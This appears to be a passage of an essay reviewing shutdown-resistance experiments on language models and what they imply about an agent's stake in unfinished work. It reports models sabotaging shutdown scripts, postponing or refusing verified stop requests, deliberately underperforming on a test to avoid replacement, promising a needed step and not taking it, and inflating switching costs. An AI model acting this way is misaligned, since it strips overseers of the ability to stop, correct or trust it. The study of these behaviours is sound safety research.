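If models act on the reason in W4, they should resist being stopped more strongly when stopping would set their goal back further. Since 2025, several groups have run experiments in which they interrupted models in the middle of tasks or asked them to decide about their own shutdown. These experiments bear on whether models have a stake in continuing, though none set out to measure it.

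### Maths problems and a shutdown script

The best-known experiment is by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), as Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and a model had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would start a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, for example by disabling the script.

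Three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the models had a task and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the prompt added that models should comply even if this interfered with their current task. It fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority "over literally any other instruction".

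Schlatter and colleagues also told some models that they would never run again after the shutdown. According to Zhang and colleagues, this modestly increased sabotage in models that already showed it. The increase could reflect a concern for survival, but the message also means that the model can't finish the problems later. That makes the shutdown closer to cancelling the task than pausing it, which gives the model a much larger stake in continuing.

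### Unclear instructions and unsaved answers

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Google DeepMind, 2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda argue that unclear instructions explain the resistance. The user had asked the model both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop it from finishing. They built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a trial as compliant only if the model's next action was to run the command that triggered the shutdown.

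| Version of the test | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance notice that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same statement, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

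In the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini complied every time too.

The 7% is less alarming than it looks because the strict definition counts harmless actions along with sabotage. Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save its results. In the version with advance notice, its reasoning in every non-compliant run mentioned finishing the task or at least not losing its progress, since it had not yet submitted the answers it had worked out. According to the handoff reply, the repair agent would behave in much the same way, because its goal gives it a reason to save its work before six o'clock. In some runs, though, Gemini went further and tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the permission to run it.

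Many of the non-compliant runs may also not have been attempts to avoid shutdown. With the original instructions, Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in a third of these runs. With advance notice, the share rose to 89%, though there were far fewer non-compliant runs.

Palisade's attempts at clear instructions had not eliminated resistance, and in Google DeepMind's test, Palisade's wording worked less well than Google DeepMind's. Unlike Palisade's, Google DeepMind's instructions told Gemini to keep running the command, because it had sometimes done nothing, apparently taking this to be how it should accept a shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work in other settings.

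### This task or survival in general

In the discussion below the post, one author distinguishes two versions of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. In the narrow version, a model has a reason to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from completing its particular task. In the general version, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whenever it gets the choice. The author thinks the narrow version and ordinary instruction-following are enough to explain the results.

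A critic replies that the narrow version is worrying enough. If staying on helps with almost any task, models will have a reason to stay on in almost any task, without needing a separate drive. On this view, the models that complied had the same reason to avoid shutdown but gave more weight to a clear instruction.

The critic is right that the narrow version matters, at least for the argument from working state. W4 is only the claim that an unfinished task gives the instance a reason to avoid ending. Evidence that models resist for the sake of the task therefore supports W4, even though people often cite it to debunk self-preservation. Resistance for the sake of the task is also the more hopeful explanation, because a good handoff can remove a reason that comes from the task but can do little about a general tendency to persist.

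The two kinds of compliance in the table mean different things for the stake formula. A clear instruction raises *c*, the cost of resisting, but doesn't change what the goal loses when the model stops. Submitting the answers first reduces the stake to about zero, but it also removes the conflict between the two instructions, so we can't tell which change produced the perfect compliance in that version.

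### Stop requests in the middle of recorded work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested models on more ordinary work than easy maths problems interrupted by a sudden shutdown script. They took a record of an agent's work, cut it off at some point, inserted a request to stop and asked a model what to do next. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or check the request's digital signature, which confirmed that it came from the trusted operator. Postponing, refusing and trying to continue the task all counted as non-compliance.

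They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three datasets, with six requests at ten sampled positions per task, for 63,000 tests in total. Non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified, the collection of software bugs; 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and 1.4% on SWE-chat, which contains recordings of developers working with coding agents. Most cases came from Qwen 3.8 27B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. Qwen reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at about 0.3% or lower on all three datasets.

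The signature check made a large difference. In earlier runs without it, Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench was 47.5% and Fable 5's was 23.0%, compared with zero when Fable 5 could check. A model that can't tell where a request comes from has some reason to ignore it, because it might be a trick. When Biyani and colleagues hid stop requests in files and query results that the agent read during its work, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly obeyed 26 of 32, and Qwen obeyed none.

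A separate model classified the reasons that agents gave for not stopping. The table shows percentages of the non-compliant responses it classified.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| Agrees to stop, but chooses "postpone" | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
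| No reason given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| Other | 12.0% | 10.1% | 17.8% |

W4 would predict the first two rows. Together they make up a quarter to a third of non-compliance, or about 1% of all Terminal-Bench tests and less elsewhere. In one case, Kimi confirmed that a request was genuine but still postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Like Gemini's attempts to submit early, this is an objection to losing work, and a harness that saved the fix would resolve it. In another case, Kimi received a token-budget warning with an instruction to stop, and replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Many cases in the "postpone" row probably reflect confusion about which command to use, since those agents had accepted the request and mentioned no unfinished work.

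### Early and late interruptions

If agents resist because they have built up valuable working state, one might expect later requests to meet more resistance. The three datasets disagree on this:

- On SWE-bench Verified, non-compliance rose unevenly from 0.3% in the first tenth of the record to 1.2% in the last.
- On Terminal-Bench 2, it was 4.0% in the first tenth, peaked at 4.5% just after the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end.
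- On SWE-chat, it stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%.

The rise in non-compliance on SWE-bench is partly connected to unfinished work. In the first four tenths of those records, no agent cited being nearly finished as a reason not to comply. Between 80% and 90% of the way through, agents cited it in 0.4% of all responses, which was more than a third of the non-compliance at that stage. On Terminal-Bench, much of the decline came from fewer doubts about the request. Agents called it suspicious in 2.8% of responses in the first tenth and 0.3% in the last.

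These results don't show how resistance relates to progress, because Biyani and colleagues measured position by counting messages or tool results. An agent halfway through its messages may have already found the fault, or may still be looking in the wrong file. Even a perfect measure of progress would not measure the agent's stake in continuing, which may fall as a coding agent writes its discoveries into the files, as Chen and colleagues' results suggested.

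### Why agents accepted cancellations

An agent whose only goal is for the tests to pass has the most to lose from cancellation (a stake of 0.9 in the earlier example), so it should resist cancellation at least as much as any other request. In their cancellation request, Biyani and colleagues told models that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not merge the changes. Models failed to comply with this request less often than with any of the other five in all three datasets. The non-compliance rates were 0.5% on SWE-bench Verified, 1.1% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.3% on SWE-chat.

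This suggests that the models mostly treated the task as something to do because someone wanted it done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot, whose objective is to benefit the human, would treat a task the same way.

The ranking alone is weak evidence because the six requests differ in several ways at once, including who seems to have sent them and how urgent they sound, and the two lowest rates are close (0.46% and 0.57% on SWE-bench). A comparison with the "scheduled shutdown" request is more informative. That request told the agent to stop all activity and "terminate this instance immediately", without mentioning whether anyone still wanted the work.

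Each of these two requests accounts for about 10,400 responses across the three datasets. The published percentages imply about 290 non-compliant responses to the scheduled shutdown and 64 to the cancellation. Among those with a classified reason, about 167 put the task first or called it nearly finished after a scheduled shutdown, compared with 6 after a cancellation. Task-based objections therefore fell much more steeply than non-compliance overall. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since an agent can hardly claim that a cancelled task comes first. But total non-compliance also fell, so the difference isn't only in the reasons agents gave.

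If this holds up, the cancellation term, which no handoff can remove, may cause less trouble in practice than the formula suggests, but only for agents whose underlying goal is to do what people ask. These tests cover tasks given in instructions, and Biyani and colleagues warn that a model pursuing a goal it acquired in training might resist more. They also measured only the response to a request that had already arrived, so an agent that talked the engineer out of sending one would count as fully compliant.

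### When the agent makes the decision

The scenarios in SurvAIval give agents much more opportunity to resist. A simulated human raises a problem that involves the agent, the agent uses its tools to find out how the solution would affect it, and the human then leaves the decision to the agent. In one scenario, a hospital pharmacy agent must report errors in its own dose checks, and the report will get it shut down. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models in 142 such scenarios and found self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. In 70% of the episodes with self-preservation, the step the human needed never happened. Self-preservation rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

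These figures can't be compared directly with the 1% to 4% in ShutdownMod, where a verified operator gave a plain order. In SurvAIval's basic scenarios, the agent faces permanent deletion with no backup, nobody will check what it did, and the work has only about a 30% chance of getting done without it. The self-preservation figures also include cases where the agent protested and then complied, although most cases were more serious.

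The more useful results come from changing one of these pressures at a time in 12 of the scenarios. The table shows the effects of two changes, as percentages of all episodes.

| Version | Agent resists, citing its own fate | Agent resists, citing the task | Agent resists and the needed step doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pressures high | 10% | 12% | 24% |
| The agent is restricted, not deleted, and keeps its configuration and data | 3% | 12% | 12% |
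| The work gets done without the agent | 10% | 6% | 16% |

Agents that cited their own fate responded to a milder fate but not to better cover for the work, while the reverse was true of agents that cited the task. Clearer direction about which tools to use, and a human who put the safety of others first, also halved the cases that cited the task without reducing the other cases. This pattern is better evidence than the stated reasons alone because it shows that those reasons predict how behaviour changes.

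The last row is the nearest existing test of the handoff reply. Ensuring that the work gets done without the agent changes *r* and *b*, the chances that someone takes over and then succeeds, and it reduced resistance as the formula predicts. But the work was covered by something like a rehearsed manual routine, not by a successor that inherited the agent's working state. In another version, agents were told that the organisation had already licensed a better successor. That should have made their stake negative, but resistance that blocked the needed step fell by only 5 percentage points, which could be chance.

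The restricted agent in the middle row keeps its data, yet it was no less likely to cite the task. That would make sense if stored data helps the task only if someone uses it. However, this version changed several sentences at once, including the description of what would happen to the agent, so it doesn't isolate the effect of saving data.

### A clinic's only notes

In one pair of SurvAIval scenarios, a human asks a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. Agents showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes when the memory contained nothing important to others, and in 54% when it held a free clinic's notes that existed nowhere else. The test did not count telling the human about the notes as self-preservation. Telling the human would have been enough, so agents that kept or copied the memory instead went further than they needed to.

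A backup should remove the reason to protect the notes, as with the repair agent's session log. But Zhang and colleagues varied whether the notes existed and didn't vary whether anyone had saved them. A third version, in which the clinic had its own copy, would have tested the handoff reply fairly directly.

Other pairs point to behavior that saving the agent's work would not prevent. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would get them replaced and deleted, compared with 5% when the score changed nothing. They had no long task to finish, so unsaved work is a poor explanation. But when a cost cut would remove one service, agents bent the rules to save an ordinary tool at least as often as to save themselves (64% against 51%, a difference that could be chance). Some of what looks like self-preservation is apparently reluctance to let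 anything useful be switched off.

### Models that judge their own replacement

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios, none involving an unfinished task, in which a company is deciding whether to replace one AI system with another that scores slightly better on standard tests. Each model considered the same scores twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the current system when it played that system, and switching when it played the replacement.

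A consistent adviser would never do this, but 13 of the 23 models did it in more than 40% of scenarios. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Most of the bias appeared when the new system was only a little better. Models playing the current system raised switching costs and operational risks that were not in the scenario, but dismissed the same costs as negligible when playing the replacement.

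These switching costs correspond to *k*, the term for delay and relearning in the stake formula. They can be real, and models playing a neutral judge also tended to keep the old system when the difference was small. But a model's estimate of them seems to depend on whether it is the one being replaced. If the repair agent warns at half past five that a successor will need two days to catch up, the engineer would do better to test this with an actual successor than to rely on the agent's estimate.

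Describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one, meaning the same model with some extra training, reduced the bias from 76.6% to 67.9% in one version of the model Qwen3-30B. In another version, which reasons before answering, the bias fell from 33.2% to 16.7%, though that version's baseline varied a lot between runs. Migliarini and colleagues take this as a sign that models resist a break in identity, which would fit Hao and Ho's finding that a model's response to replacement depends on what it takes itself to be. Another possible explanation is that switching to a close relative of the current system is cheaper.

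A low rate doesn't prove good judgment either. When Migliarini and colleagues used real models and their published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by almost any model, including ones with worse scores. It may have been consistent because it deferred to every proposed replacement, which would be a poor policy if a company needs a model that can repair its codebase.

### What behaviour reveals about motive

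Training can directly produce the explanations an agent gives for its behavior, which are the most obvious evidence of its motive. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on sample answers that argued against shutdown by citing lost context, working relationships and unfinished work. One of these models played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. A judge gave its replies 8 out of 10 for self-preservation because it clearly argued for staying on, though it neither refused nor deceived anyone. A model with this training could cite unfinished work because it learned to, whether or not stopping would set the work back.

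A model's explanation can also omit some of its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues could read the private reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In 35 of its 79 episodes with self-preservation, that reasoning was mainly about the model's own survival, but the model told the human so in only 17 of them. Across all models, what agents said matched what they did in just 43% of self-preservation cases. In another 35%, the agent promised to take the necessary step and then didn't.

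Experiments that change the situation avoid some of these problems, because they don't rely on what the agent says about itself. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) gave agents the chance to break a rule to complete a task. Making the forbidden shortcut more useful to the task increased violations more than raising the task's importance or threatening the agent's existence did. Like the results on task-citing agents in SurvAIval, this supports an explanation based on the task. But the researchers found no direct evidence that the agents were planning strategically against their users.

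Even when an agent clearly resists less once its work is safe, more than one motive is possible. It may want the work done, may be playing the part of a conscientious employee, or may have learned that graders reward finished tasks. The difference may not matter much for predicting what the repair agent will do at six o'clock, since all three motives would lead it to resist less once the work is safe. It matters more in unfamiliar situations, such as a correction, where the motives could lead to different behaviour.

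Many models also suspect that they are being tested. In its reasoning, Kimi K3 described 95% of its SurvAIval episodes as probable tests, yet it still showed self-preservation in 29% of them. In ShutdownMod, other models acting as judges found the SWE-chat sessions harder to recognise as tests than the sessions from the two benchmarks, but inserting the stop request made even the SWE-chat sessions look much more like tests.

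### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary only whether an agent's work is saved and whether someone will resume it. Existing studies change the agent's fate, the usefulness of the work or the wording of the request, usually along with something else. A direct test could use Biyani and colleagues' method, keeping the recorded work and the signed request the same while varying whether the harness saves or deletes the full record and whether a successor will continue the task.

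For the repair agent, suppose a successor with the full record is as likely to finish as the original, at 90%. With only the files, suppose it has a 60% chance and faces a restart cost of 0.1. The stake in each condition would then be:

| | A successor continues | Nobody continues |
|---|---|---|
| Full record saved | 0 | 0.9 |
| Record deleted, files kept | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Different motives should produce different patterns of behaviour. An agent that acts on its stake should care about saving the record only when someone will use it. An agent that wants its own process to keep running should resist equally in all four conditions. An agent that values its memories for their own sake should object to deletion even when nobody continues the work. An agent that obeys authorised requests should stop every time.

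In the conditions without a successor, the message should explain that the company still needs the repairs but has nobody to continue them. If it implies that the company no longer wants the repairs, the agent may accept the shutdown for the same reason that models accepted cancellation. The agent also has to believe the statements about the record and the successor, so the operator's signature should cover them as well as the order to stop.

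The researchers should also measure how much the task actually loses when an agent is replaced. At each interruption point, they could let the original agent continue in some runs, start a successor from the saved record in others, and give a successor only the files in the rest. KC and Budathoki's study of handoffs included successors but not uninterrupted originals. With both, researchers could compare agents' resistance with the actual loss to the task and see whether agents overestimate that loss.

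The main practical difficulty is that many current models hardly ever resist a verified request. Detecting a halving of the 3.6% rate on Terminal-Bench would take roughly 1,300 independent tests per condition, which is feasible, but a model that refuses one request in a thousand would require far more. For such models, a better measure might be how they use an option the operator explicitly permits, such as asking for up to thirty more minutes at a stated cost to the company. A model that never disobeys could still ask for more time when nobody has saved its work, and researchers could count the minutes it requests.
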